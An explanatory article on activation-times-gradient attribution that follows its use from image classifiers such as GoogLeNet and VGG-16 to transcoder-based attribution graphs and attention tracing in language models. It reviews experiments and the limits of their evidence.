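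### Attribution between hidden layers in GoogLeNet

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used the product to connect hidden layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. For a combination of neurons, Olah and colleagues added up the neurons' contributions, which equals the dot product of their activations with the gradient.

Their interface lets the reader follow these scores through the network. Pointing at a position in one layer brings up heatmaps of the positions connected to it in the other hidden layers. Clicking on a channel shows the lower-layer channels that contributed most to it and the higher-layer channels it supports most. Each channel appears as an image generated to represent what it detects, so the reader sees something like a floppy ear instead of an index number.

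Olah and colleagues had to adjust the gradient for the heatmaps because GoogLeNet contains max-pooling steps, which pass on only the largest value in each small patch of the image. In an ordinary backward pass, the position with the largest value gets the entire gradient and its neighbours get none, which produced noise and checkerboard patterns. They instead shared the gradient among the positions in proportion to their activations, then cancelled out the remaining checkerboard.

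They were cautious about attribution in general, writing that there was no clear right answer about which method to use and that recent work had found many existing ones unreliable. One worry was *path dependence*, which means that when features interact, the credit each one gets can depend on the order in which we imagine switching them on. In the four-feature example, if we start with every feature at zero, so that the unit is silent, and switch on A, then B, then D, the unit's activation rises by 0.2, rises by another 1.5 and then falls by 1.0. If we switch on D first, then A, then B, the activation stays at zero until B is switched on, so B gets credit for the entire final activation of 0.7.

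Olah and colleagues argue that path dependence is clearly not a concern between adjacent layers, because the mapping between them is "essentially linear". They consider attribution there to be "on firm grounding", apart from what they call technicalities about correlated inputs.

The argument is correct for the pre-activation, where A adds 0.4, B adds 1.5 and D subtracts 1.0 in either order. For the activation, it holds only while the unit keeps firing, as the two orders show. The argument is therefore strongest for explaining the weighted sum of a unit one layer up. It needs an ablation check when removing a feature might silence the unit.

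Their case for layers further apart is weaker. They say that, in their experience, attributing the output to high-level features is much more consistent than attributing it to the input, and they don't believe path dependence dominates the results, but they give no measurements to support this. The weighted-sum argument also doesn't apply, since removing a feature can switch units on and off in every layer in between.

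## Tests on image networks

In an image network, a channel's activations form a map, with one value for each position in the picture. A floppy-ear channel might be strongly active at the ear, weakly active at a fold in a curtain and zero everywhere else. The gradient of the higher unit with respect to the channel is also a map, because an ear may affect the unit in one position but not in another.

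Activation times gradient therefore gives a separate contribution for every position of every channel. VGG-16, an image classifier published in 2015, has layers with 512 channels on a 28 × 28 grid, so each of these layers gives about 400,000 contributions for one higher unit. That is too many to read, so researchers need a rule for reducing them to a short list of channels.

### Gradient-based activation propagation

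Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Deeply Explain CNN via Hierarchical Decomposition*, proposed such a rule, called gradient-based activation propagation (gAP). It works as follows:

1. Choose one response to explain, either the score of a class or one channel's activation at one position.
2. Backpropagate from that response to a lower layer. This gives a gradient map G_k for each lower channel k.
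3. Multiply the gradient map by the channel's activation map F_k, position by position, to get a contribution map A_k = G_k × F_k.
4. Average A_k over all positions. The average is the channel's score.
5. Keep the few channels with the highest scores.
6. In each of these channels, find the position where A_k is largest. The activation at that position is the next response to explain, so return to step 2 with a lower layer.

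In VGG-16, the process starts at the class score and moves down through the last convolutional layer of each of the five stages. From top to bottom, these layers have 512, 512, 256, 128 and 64 channels. Following every channel, even at only one position each, would produce about 550 billion chains from the class score to the lowest of these layers, while keeping three channels at each step produces 243.

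For one photograph of a person, the channels that most supported the class "person" included face and hand detectors. The face detector's response broke down into eye, nose and lower-jaw detectors, and those broke down into edges and blobs. When several channels' contribution maps overlapped almost completely, Cheng and colleagues displayed only one of them.

The images that illustrate each channel come from guided backpropagation, a method that discards negative gradients on the way down to the pixels. They make the diagram easy to read but are poor evidence that it is right. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) lists guided backpropagation among the methods that produce the same picture even after the network's weights are randomised. Cheng and colleagues ran this check on gAP itself, using heatmaps made by continuing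 the process down to the pixels of ResNet-18. Randomising the weights changed the heatmaps substantially, and training the network on shuffled labels also changed them. A method that failed these checks would be useless for explaining a network, but passing them doesn't establish that the scores are accurate.

### How gAP relates to Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is a popular method for showing which parts of an image supported a class. It averages each channel's gradient over all positions to get one weight per channel, multiplies the channel's activation map by that weight, and adds the weighted maps into a single heatmap. gAP keeps the channels' maps separate, which makes it possible to pick out one channel and explain it in turn.

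For some networks, adding up the gAP maps gives exactly the Grad-CAM heatmap. These networks end with global average pooling, which averages each channel of the last convolutional layer over all positions, and then compute each class score as a weighted sum of the averages. A small rise in a channel's activation has the same effect on the class score wherever it occurs, so the gradient is the same at every position. The average gradient then equals the gradient at each position, and

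Σ_k average(G_k) × F_k = Σ_k G_k × F_k = Σ_k A_k

Activation times gradient and Grad-CAM can disagree when the gradient varies across positions. Suppose a channel has activations of 4 and 0 at two positions, and the gradients there are 0 and 2. Both products are zero because the channel is active only where it has no effect on the higher unit. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to get 1 and multiplies this by the activations, which gives 4 at the first position and 0 at the second, so it would highlight the position where the channel has no effect. Gradients in hidden layers usually vary in this way, so multiplying before averaging works better for explaining a hidden unit.

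*Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) had already summed the same product, activation times gradient, over the channels of any chosen layer. It used separate maps for the biases so that the total accounts for the whole class score. On a photograph of a gazelle, most of the maps concentrated on the animal. The bias map for the last convolutional layer was strongest around the edges, which the researchers considered an artefact.

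### Predicted and measured effects in VGG-16

To test the scores, Cheng and colleagues replaced one lower channel at a time with its average activation and measured how far the higher response fell. They then calculated the correlation between these drops and four possible scores. A correlation of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship. The results on ImageNet were these:

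| Score | Class score from stage 5 | Stage 5 from stage 4 | Stage 4 from stage 3 | Stage 3 from stage 2 | Stage 2 from stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of activation × gradient | 0.985 | 0.959 | 0.933 | 0.898 | 0.895 |
| Largest activation × gradient | 0.897 | 0.912 | 0.894 | 0.864 | 0.890 |
| Average gradient | 0.623 | 0.421 | 0.497 | 0.545 | 0.472 |
| Largest gradient | 0.454 | 0.456 | 0.567 | 0.594 | 0.606 |

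The averaged product was the best score at every level, and the results on PASCAL VOC, a second image dataset, were nearly the same. Four of the five columns are about hidden responses, so they directly test explaining a higher unit by a lower layer. The test also covers layers that aren't neighbours, where the weighted-sum argument doesn't apply. Cheng and colleagues derived gAP for neighbouring layers and relied on experiments like this one to justify skipping layers.

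The original table labels its first row "average activation", which is easy to misread because in this paper an "activation map" is the product of the activation and the gradient. No row shows how well a channel's ordinary activation predicts the drop, so the experiment shows that the product beats the gradient alone, but not how much it beats activation alone.

Squaring the correlations gives the share of variance in the measured drops that a straight line through the scores accounts for, which is about 97% at the highest step and about 80% at the lowest. Distance between the layers can't fully explain the decline, because the lowest step crosses fewer convolutional layers than the three steps above it.

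Correlation also ignores the size of the errors. If every predicted drop were twice the real one, the correlation would still be 1, so the table doesn't show whether an individual estimate is typically off by 5% or by 50%. The scores couldn't match the drops in size anyway, because gAP averages the products over positions, while the estimated effect of removing a whole channel is their sum. The product also estimates the effect of setting a channel to zero, while the experiment replaced the channel with its average.

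Contributions were also very uneven, with a few channels responsible for most of the effect in each layer. Large values dominate a correlation, so a score can correlate well with the contributions by getting those few channels right, even if it orders the others badly. This matters little for finding just the top three channels, but more for ruling a channel out.

In the higher layers, Cheng and colleagues found many channels with nearly the same contribution map. If two such channels can substitute for each other, removing only one may change little, so a score that matches the effects of single removals can miss their combined effect. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest grouping channels with overlapping maps before analysing them.

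Measuring every channel's effect by removal took about 10 seconds per image on a graphics card, while gAP took about 50 milliseconds.

### Keeping or removing the top channels

Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the top channels alone could reproduce the network's decision. They started from the class VGG-16 predicted, kept the k highest-scoring channels each time they explained a response, and classified the image using only those channels. With k = 16, the reduced network was about as accurate as the original and made the same prediction on almost every image.

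This is weaker evidence than it seems. Sixteen channels were selected for each response, not for each layer, so sixteen channels in stage 5 could each lead to a different sixteen in stage 4, which would be half of that layer. The selection also depended on the predicted class, so it favoured channels that supported that class and tended to discard channels that supported competing classes. This partly explains the agreement with the original prediction.

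In the opposite test, Cheng and colleagues removed the 5, 10, 15 or 20 most important channels and measured the network's accuracy on ImageNet. Removing the channels chosen by gAP lowered accuracy more than removing those chosen by LRP, by conductance (a version of integrated gradients for hidden units) or by ordinary activation times gradient. gAP is also based on activation times gradient, so the multiplication can't explain why its results differ from the ordinary version's. The ordinary version scores each channel directly against the final class, while gAP passes credit down only through the channels it has already selected. Cheng and colleagues think this reduces interference from unimportant channels.

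### A dog classified as a cat

In one example, VGG-16 classified a photograph of a dog as a cat with 99% confidence. gAP attributed 32.3% of the decision to one channel in stage 5. The stage 4 channel that contributed most to that channel was most active at the dog's ear. The image patches that activate this stage 4 channel most strongly are cat ears, and the dog's ear had a similar shape. When the researchers covered the ear, the network classified the animal as a dog with 65% confidence.

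A heatmap of the class score could have highlighted the ear, but it wouldn't have shown that a cat-ear detector was responding there. The covering experiment supports the diagnosis without relying on gradients. But covering the ear also changes the input to every other detector that responds in that area, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cat-ear channel's effect. Ablating that channel would have been a more specific test.

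Some of the other explanations were less expected. In a photograph of a boat, one stage 5 channel responded to the boat, but its largest contribution from stage 4 came from a channel active over the sea. Cheng and colleagues compared contribution maps with labelled regions across many images and found that water, sky and buildings were the most common context for boats, and tree, sky and grass for birds. These labels record where a lower channel contributed, so we would still have to look at the images that activate it to learn what it detects.

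Another test used an image of a picket fence that an attacker had altered slightly so that VGG-16 would classify it as a church. The peak activations of the four most important picket-fence channels fell by between 4.7 and 14.5, and those of the four most important church channels rose by between 5.5 and 16.4. The same pattern appeared on average over the whole ImageNet validation set.

### Why pruning can select silent neurons

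Even if a small set of neurons reproduces a network's output, as in the reduced-network test, the original network may have produced that output in a different way. Khakzar and colleagues examined this problem for pruning methods, which search for the smallest set of neurons that leaves the response to one input unchanged.

Removing one neuron can activate another. In the four-feature example, when D has an activation of 4, the higher unit's pre-activation is −0.3, so the unit is inactive. If we prune D, the pre-activation rises to 1.7 and the unit becomes active. A pruning method could then keep this unit because it helps restore the output, even though it did not contribute to the original response.

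Khakzar and colleagues demonstrated this with an algorithm they designed to fail. It scores every neuron by the absolute value of activation times gradient, removes the lowest-scoring one, and recalculates the scores. But it never removes a neuron whose score is zero, so inactive neurons stay in the network until removing other neurons activates them. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images and kept 10% of the neurons. About 69% of the neurons they kept had been inactive on the original image.

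That figure shows only that pruning can fail badly. The result for distillation guided routing, an existing method, is more informative. This method gives each neuron an adjustable gate and pushes as many gates as possible towards zero. When all the gates started at 1, about 8% of the selected neurons had originally been inactive. Starting the gates at random values moved the selection further from the originally active neurons.

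Khakzar and colleagues recommend choosing neurons by their contributions in the intact network, using either activation times gradient or integrated gradients. A neuron that is silent in the intact network has an activation of zero, so both formulas necessarily give it a score of zero and neither method can select it.

To test whether the selected neurons carry the relevant information, the researchers generated an image that maximised the network's response with only those neurons available. For a photograph of figs, contribution-based selections of 2% of the neurons produced images of figs. Most pruning-based selections produced something like noise, with the exception of distillation guided routing started at 1. These are a few illustrated cases, so they don't measure how often the result holds.

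A larger set of tests used the selected neurons to make heatmaps of the input. Khakzar and colleagues froze all the other neurons at their current values and took the gradient with respect to the pixels. One test removed the least important pixels first and measured how much the output changed. The other removed the most important pixels, retrained the network on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. Lower numbers are better in both:

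| Method | ImageNet, least important pixels removed | CIFAR-10, retrained | Birdsnap, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient on neurons | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| Integrated gradients on neurons | 0.010 | 0.574 | 0.099 |
| Gradient × input on pixels | 0.043 | 0.723 | 0.242 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.041 | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.009 | 0.584 | 0.096 |

Scoring neurons instead of pixels made a large difference. Using integrated gradients instead of the simple product made only a small one, even though integrated gradients took 50 steps. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that scoring neurons works better because each neuron responds to a group of related pixels. These networks were ResNets, so the result isn't specific to VGG-16, but the test evaluates the neurons only indirectly, through the pixels they point to.

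### Vision transformers

Cheng and colleagues compared scores with the effects of removals only in VGG-16, now an old design. Many newer image models are transformers, which divide a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Simple gradient estimates have performed less well on these models.

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) looked for the connections that two vision transformers, ViT-B and OpenCLIP, use to recognise a class. They compared each photograph with a copy in which software had erased the object and filled in the background. They scored each connection with edge attribution patching (EAP), which multiplies the change in the connection's signal between the two images by the gradient. This is the same kind of product as activation times gradient, but it measures the change from the altered photograph instead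 of from zero. They kept the highest-scoring connections, gave the others their values from the altered photograph, and checked whether the model still recognised the class.

On ViT-B, connections chosen by EAP did little better than connections chosen at random. A version with integrated gradients was consistently better, and using three, five or ten steps made little difference. This suggests that relying on the slope at the original image was part of the problem. The researchers' own method, which tests connections by replacing their signals, did far better. It kept nearly all of ViT-B's accuracy with fewer than 10% of the connections, about a tenth as many as integrated gradients needed for similar accuracy. It takes more computing time because it has to test every connection at least once.

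These results don't contradict the high correlations in VGG-16, because the two experiments measure different things. Cheng and colleagues tested whether a score predicts the effect of removing one channel. Żukowska and colleagues removed most of the network's connections together, and good estimates of single removals can fail to predict the combined effect if the connections interact. Their method also updates the network after each removal, whereas EAP ranks everything once, so some of their method's advantage may come from updating rather than from more accurate individual measurements. Their target was a class score, so the experiment doesn't show how well EAP would explain a hidden unit.

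Khakzar and colleagues' warning also applies to this kind of search, which removes parts of a network while trying to preserve the output. Żukowska and colleagues have some evidence that the model uses the connections they found. They identified the connections through which text placed on an image misleads OpenCLIP, and suppressed the text's influence on them. With large text, this cut the attack's success rate from 39.1% to 2.8%. Intervening on the same number of random connections did not have this effect.

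Ablation is harder to interpret in a transformer. Melander and colleagues found that removing an entire MLP or attention layer from one block of ViT-B lowered performance by only about 10%, because the residual stream carries information around the missing layer. Removing the channels chosen by contribution was also less effective than in ResNet-50. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) notes that transformers rescale their activations with layer normalization, which can shrink the change in a class score even when the ablation changes the decision. For transformers, the study therefore measures the loss of accuracy instead of the drop in the score, which is the kind of measure Cheng and colleagues used.

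*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) explains hidden units in a transformer, using SAE features in CLIP ViT-L/14. For each feature, the researchers pasted only the image patches with the highest attribution scores onto a blank canvas and measured how much of the feature's activation returned. They compared this with the result for the patches where the feature was most active. The patches selected by attribution restored much more of the activation across the layers, and slightly more even for features that mainly depend on one area of the image. This is good evidence that a feature's activation map is a poor guide to what caused the activation. The best attribution method was AttnLRP, a form of LRP adapted to transformers. The candidate causes were patches of the input, so the experiment doesn't test activation times gradient between two hidden layers.

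## Contributions between learned features in language models

Between neighbouring layers of a simple network, a lower-layer feature's contribution is exactly what it adds to the higher unit's pre-activation. Learned features in a transformer are rarely connected this simply. Suppose one feature fires on the word "Dallas" in layer 5 and another fires at the end of the sentence in layer 9. A signal from the first to the second may pass through MLPs, attention and normalization, all of which are nonlinear.

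MLPs are a problem because a learned feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. The gradient through an MLP therefore changes with the input, as Dunefsky and colleagues point out.

An attention layer consists of several *heads*, which copy information between tokens. A head computes a score for each token it can copy from, converts the scores into proportions that add up to 1 (the *attention pattern*), and copies information from the tokens in those proportions. A feature can therefore affect a later one by being part of what the head copies, or by changing how much the head copies from each token.

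Normalization divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the next part of the model uses it. Every active feature affects that size, so removing one feature rescales all the others.

An ordinary gradient through all of this would be the slope of a strongly curved function, so it would poorly predict the effect of removing a feature.

### A linear path from one transcoder feature to another

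Transcoders deal with the MLPs. For an MLP input x, a transcoder computes its feature activations f and its output y as

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)  y = W_dec f + b_dec

Each feature has an *encoder* vector, which determines what it responds to, and a *decoder* vector, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. A later feature at the same token reads a sum that includes the earlier feature's decoder vector. Dunefsky and colleagues show that the contribution of feature s to a later feature t is then

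a_s × (d_s · e_t)

where a_s is the earlier feature's activation, d_s is its decoder vector and e_t is the later feature's encoder vector. The dot product doesn't depend on the input.

Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions. The earlier feature has an activation of 3 and a decoder vector of (1, 2), and the later feature has an encoder vector of (0.5, 0.25). The weight between them is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1, so the contribution is 3 × 1 = 3. We get the same result from the earlier feature's output, since it adds (3, 6) to the residual stream, and the dot product of (3, 6) with the encoder vector is 3 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.25 = 3.

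This works even though a transcoder has the same design as a simple MLP, including a ReLU. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* that the original MLP applies its nonlinear functions in neurons that lie between the features we want to connect, while a transcoder applies them within the features themselves, after each feature has added up its inputs. The pre-activation is therefore a weighted sum again.

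Attention becomes linear if we hold the attention pattern fixed at its values from the original run. A head then multiplies whatever it copies by a fixed matrix and by the share of its attention that the source token gets. If the head in our example turns the decoder vector (1, 2) into (2, 1) and gives the source token 40% of its attention, the weight through that head is 0.4 × (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25) = 0.5, and the contribution is 1.5. On a prompt where the head gives that token only 10% of its attention, the contribution falls to 0.375, although neither feature's vectors have changed.

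Normalization becomes linear if we hold the divisor fixed, but the contributions we compute are then only estimates for the original model, because removing a feature also changes the divisor. They are exact for the model with fixed divisors. Suppose everything in the residual stream except the earlier feature adds up to (0, −2), and the total with that feature is (3, 4). The total has length 5, and if the model divides by the length, the later feature's value is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5. With the divisor fixed, the earlier feature contributes 3 / 5 = 0.6 of this, so removing it should lower the value to −0.1. In the original model, removing it also shrinks the divisor from 5 to 2, and the value drops to −0.25.

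Ge and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to a hidden feature in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, that is active inside square brackets. On text of the form "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", an opening-bracket feature contributed 104.1% of the activation at "1", 102.6% at "2" and 314.2% at "3". On average, 83.8% of this contribution passed through a single attention head. A closing-bracket feature suppressed the activation through the same head. The contribution at "3" is as high as 314.2% because the inner bracket has just closed, so a large positive contribution and a large negative one mostly cancel, leaving a small total activation.

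### The edges in Circuit Tracing

In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic extended this approach to whole graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. They studied an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, by training *cross-layer transcoders*. Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku.

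Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder doesn't reproduce the original model very well. On tokens that the 18-layer model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, the top prediction using the largest transcoder matched the original model's about half the time. The researchers build a separate *local replacement model* for each prompt. It uses the attention patterns and normalization divisors from the original run and adds back the transcoder's errors, so its activations and output match the original model's exactly on that prompt.

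An *attribution graph* describes the local replacement model. Its nodes are active features, input tokens, transcoder errors and possible output tokens. The edge from an earlier feature s to a later feature t is

A_s→t = a_s × w_s→t

Here w_s→t is the virtual weight, which adds up the effects of every linear path between the two features, through the residual stream and through the fixed attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues note that it is also the derivative of the later feature's pre-activation with respect to the earlier feature's activation, with the nonlinear parts (attention, normalization and the MLPs) frozen. An edge is therefore the earlier feature's activation times this gradient.

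To compute the edges, the researchers start a backward pass from the later feature's encoder vector. At each earlier layer, they take the dot product of the resulting gradient with each active feature's decoder vector, then multiply by that feature's activation. The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, apart from any bias. The feature fires only if its pre-activation is above a threshold.

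The gradient stops at other features, so an edge covers only the direct effect. Indirect effects appear as paths with two or more edges.

In one case study, the 18-layer model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The graph had two main paths. In one, features on "plays" and "sport" supported features that promote the names of sports. In the other, features for Michael Jordan supported basketball features, which raised the score for "basketball" and lowered the score for "football". Suppressing either the sport features or the Michael Jordan features affected the answer much more than it affected the other group, as expected if the paths run in parallel.

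The linear edges also limit what a feature can detect in one step. Suppose a feature receives separate inputs for the two numbers in an addition problem and should fire whenever they sum to 5. Its pre-activations for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs of problems use the same four inputs. If both pre-activations in the first pair are above the threshold, at least one in the second pair must be too, so the feature also fires on a sum of 4 or 6.

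The model therefore needs an intermediate step, and Ameisen and colleagues found one in Haiku. For 36 + 59, one group of features fires when the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9, and it supports features for sums that end in 5. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the model's answer from 95 to 98, which fits a calculation that gets the last digit from 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

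### Error nodes, influence and pruning

A transcoder never reproduces an MLP's output perfectly. If its features add (3, 6) to the residual stream in our two-dimensional example but the real MLP adds (4, 6), the error is (1, 0). This error contributes 0.5 to the later feature's input, so the graph includes an error node with an edge of 0.5 to that feature. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the graph doesn't explain where the error came from.

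These errors can hide the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalisation, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace the refusal back to the words that triggered it. Ge and colleagues left the errors out of the simplified graphs they analysed, but errors affect the model's behaviour, and including them shows how much the graph leaves unexplained.

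A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers need a measure of which nodes matter. They call it *influence*, and it includes indirect effects. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its rescaled edges, and a node's influence on another is the total strength of all paths between them. If A supplies 20% of C's input directly and 60% of B's input, and B supplies 50% of C's input, then A's influence on C is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. With the rescaled edges in a matrix A, the influences are

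A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Influence has no sign, so a feature that strongly suppresses another can have the same influence as one that activates it.

Ameisen and colleagues use influence to calculate two scores. The *completeness* score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens instead of errors, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. The *replacement* score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the input tokens without starting at an error. For one example prompt, the scores were these:

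| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are nearly equal, but the replacement scores differ because errors accumulate along a path. If 20% of every node's input came from errors, 64% of the influence would remain after two steps and 41% after four. Cross-layer transcoders tend to produce shorter paths. On another example prompt, the average path from the input to the output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. Cross-layer transcoders also did better on average over a larger set of prompts.

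Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may be less accurate. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from separate transcoders contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph merged into features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues also saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer graph couldn't show. If the original model does this too, the simpler graph is wrong about how the later features became active.

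To prune a graph, the researchers keep the nodes with the most influence on the output, up to a chosen share of the total, and then prune the remaining edges in a similar way. For a prompt about an invented acronym, the choice of threshold had these effects:

| Approximate share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
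| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

This pruning is meant to explain the model's output. It may remove a feature that is a major cause of a hidden unit's activation because that unit has little effect on the next token. To explain the hidden unit, we should start from its incoming edges in the unpruned graph, or measure influence on the unit instead of the output.

Ge and colleagues prune during the backward pass. When a feature's contribution to the target is below a threshold, they stop the gradient there, so features further down get no credit for effects that pass through it. This resembles gAP, which passes credit down only through selected channels. On 20 prompts that required GPT-2 Small to work out who received an object, pruning during the backward pass recovered more of the original output than pruning after an ordinary backward pass, for graphs of the same size.

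### Do the graphs predict the effects of interventions?

The local replacement model is built to match the original model on the prompt, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. The two models could compute the same activations in different ways. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features in the original model and compared the results with the graph.

For 20 prompts, researchers ablated every feature in the graph and recorded how the downstream features changed. The change in a later feature, relative to its original activation, had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the earlier feature's influence on it in the graph. The graph was a fairly good guide to which features had large effects, but Spearman correlation compares only rankings, and the test doesn't show whether the graph predicted the size or direction of each effect.

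The 0.72 correlation also doesn't test individual edges, because influence includes every path between two features and the ablation included knock-on effects. Ameisen and colleagues explain that their interventions are almost certain to confirm a direct edge when attention is frozen, because the edge and the intervention use the same encoder and decoder vectors. If A activates B and B activates C, intervening on A is almost certain to change B, but it is less certain that C will change too. A correlation that mixes direct and indirect effects is therefore weaker evidence for the graph than it first appears.

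A related test on 20 prompts compared three predictors of how much ablating a feature would change the model's output. Influence was the best predictor, followed by the direct edge to the output and then the feature's activation. Direct contributions therefore leave out much of a feature's effect on a distant target.

The researchers also made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, and compared the responses in later layers. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. Agreement got much worse over further layers. The sizes of the responses diverged more than their directions, which the researchers suspect is due to the fixed normalization. So a contribution from a feature one or two layers below is more trustworthy than a long chain of contributions,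 even if every edge in the chain is large.

Most of the case studies relied on stronger interventions than ablation. Setting a group of features to zero often wasn't enough to change the model's answer, so the researchers set them to the negative of their original values or to larger negative multiples. They also searched over ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect. These experiments support claims that one group of features activates another, but they don't confirm the numbers on the edges.

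### What frozen attention hides

All of these edges treat the attention pattern as fixed, so they show what information a head moved but not why it attended to that token. The researchers also froze attention in the original model during these tests, so the results don't measure how much this omission matters.

Attribution graphs sometimes leave out the step we most want to understand. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph connects features on the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction. This is true but unhelpful, because it doesn't explain why the model copied that word and not another. Similarly, when Haiku chose option B in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter "B" but omitted the step where the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen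 and colleagues write that graphs for many such prompts are "essentially useless".

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues tried to fill this gap in a July 2025 follow-up, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention head computes a score by taking the dot product of a vector from the current token (the *query*) and a vector from a token it might attend to (the *key*). If we write both vectors as sums of features, the score becomes a sum with one term for every pair of query and key features, plus terms for biases and errors. If a query feature has an activation of 2, a key feature has an activation of 3 and the weight between them is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score.

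Ordinary activation times gradient doesn't work well here. The gradient with respect to the query feature is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and multiplying by its activation of 2 gives 3. The key feature also gets 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3, so together they receive 6 for a term worth 3. Listing the pair as a single cause avoids dividing the credit but requires searching far more candidates. Ge and colleagues had already split attention scores into pairs like this in GPT-2 Small. In a sentence where the model copied the "M" of "WebM", they found that a feature for "Web" was attending to features that fire just after "Web".

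Explaining one head's scores is useful only if we know that the head mattered. The number of possible routes through attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues solve this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and connecting only adjacent layers, so that each edge passes through at most one attention layer. They can then calculate how much of an edge passes through each head.

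In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that copied "Sally" attended partly to names in general and partly to the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature on "Sally", but only in its effect on the attention scores of a selected 3% to 10% of heads. Haiku stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice example, the heads responded to features that mark an answer as correct, and adding those features to a wrong option changed the model's choice. It remained partly unclear where the correctness features came from, because error nodes obscured the inputs those features received from other tokens.

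Ordinary edges can also be misleading in another example. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. A feature for plausible properties fires in the first case, and one for mismatched statements fires in the second. Both receive strong edges from features on "banana", and the differences between those source features don't explain why the results differ. But the edges pass through different heads, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Changing the colour features in the inputs to these heads flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No".

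The new method gives up some of the advantages of transcoders. Edges through the MLPs are no longer linear, so they are ordinary gradients that may be accurate only very close to the actual input. The method also explains attention scores before the head converts them into proportions. A token can receive more attention because its own score rose or because other tokens' scores fell, and Kamath and colleagues still have to look for the second case by hand.

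### Graphs made of ordinary neurons

Transcoders take a lot of computation to train and add errors to the graph. Arora and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems by drawing the edges between the model's own MLP neurons. They score these edges with RelP, a version of activation times gradient that also holds attention and normalization fixed. There are no error nodes because the neurons produce the MLP's output exactly.

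To test the edges, Arora and colleagues used subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which gave up to 500,000 possible edges per example, and weighted each edge by the later neuron's contribution to the output. They kept the strongest edges and ablated any neuron left without incoming or outgoing edges. With about 100,000 edges, the remaining network preserved over 80% of the model's preference for the correct verb form. Edges from integrated gradients did worse. This test checks the edges only indirectly, through the surviving neurons' effect on the final answer. It doesn't measure how well an edge predicts the change in one neuron when we ablate another.

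They also repeated a case study that Anthropic had done with cross-layer transcoders, in which a model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups with roles such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups matched the kinds of features in the original study, although the model and units were different. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

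The researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and removed 12 others that were active on every dataset and at many token positions. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping. For each neuron, it uses activation times gradient to calculate how much every input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. An algorithm then groups neurons with similar contributions of both kinds, and a language model writes the descriptions.

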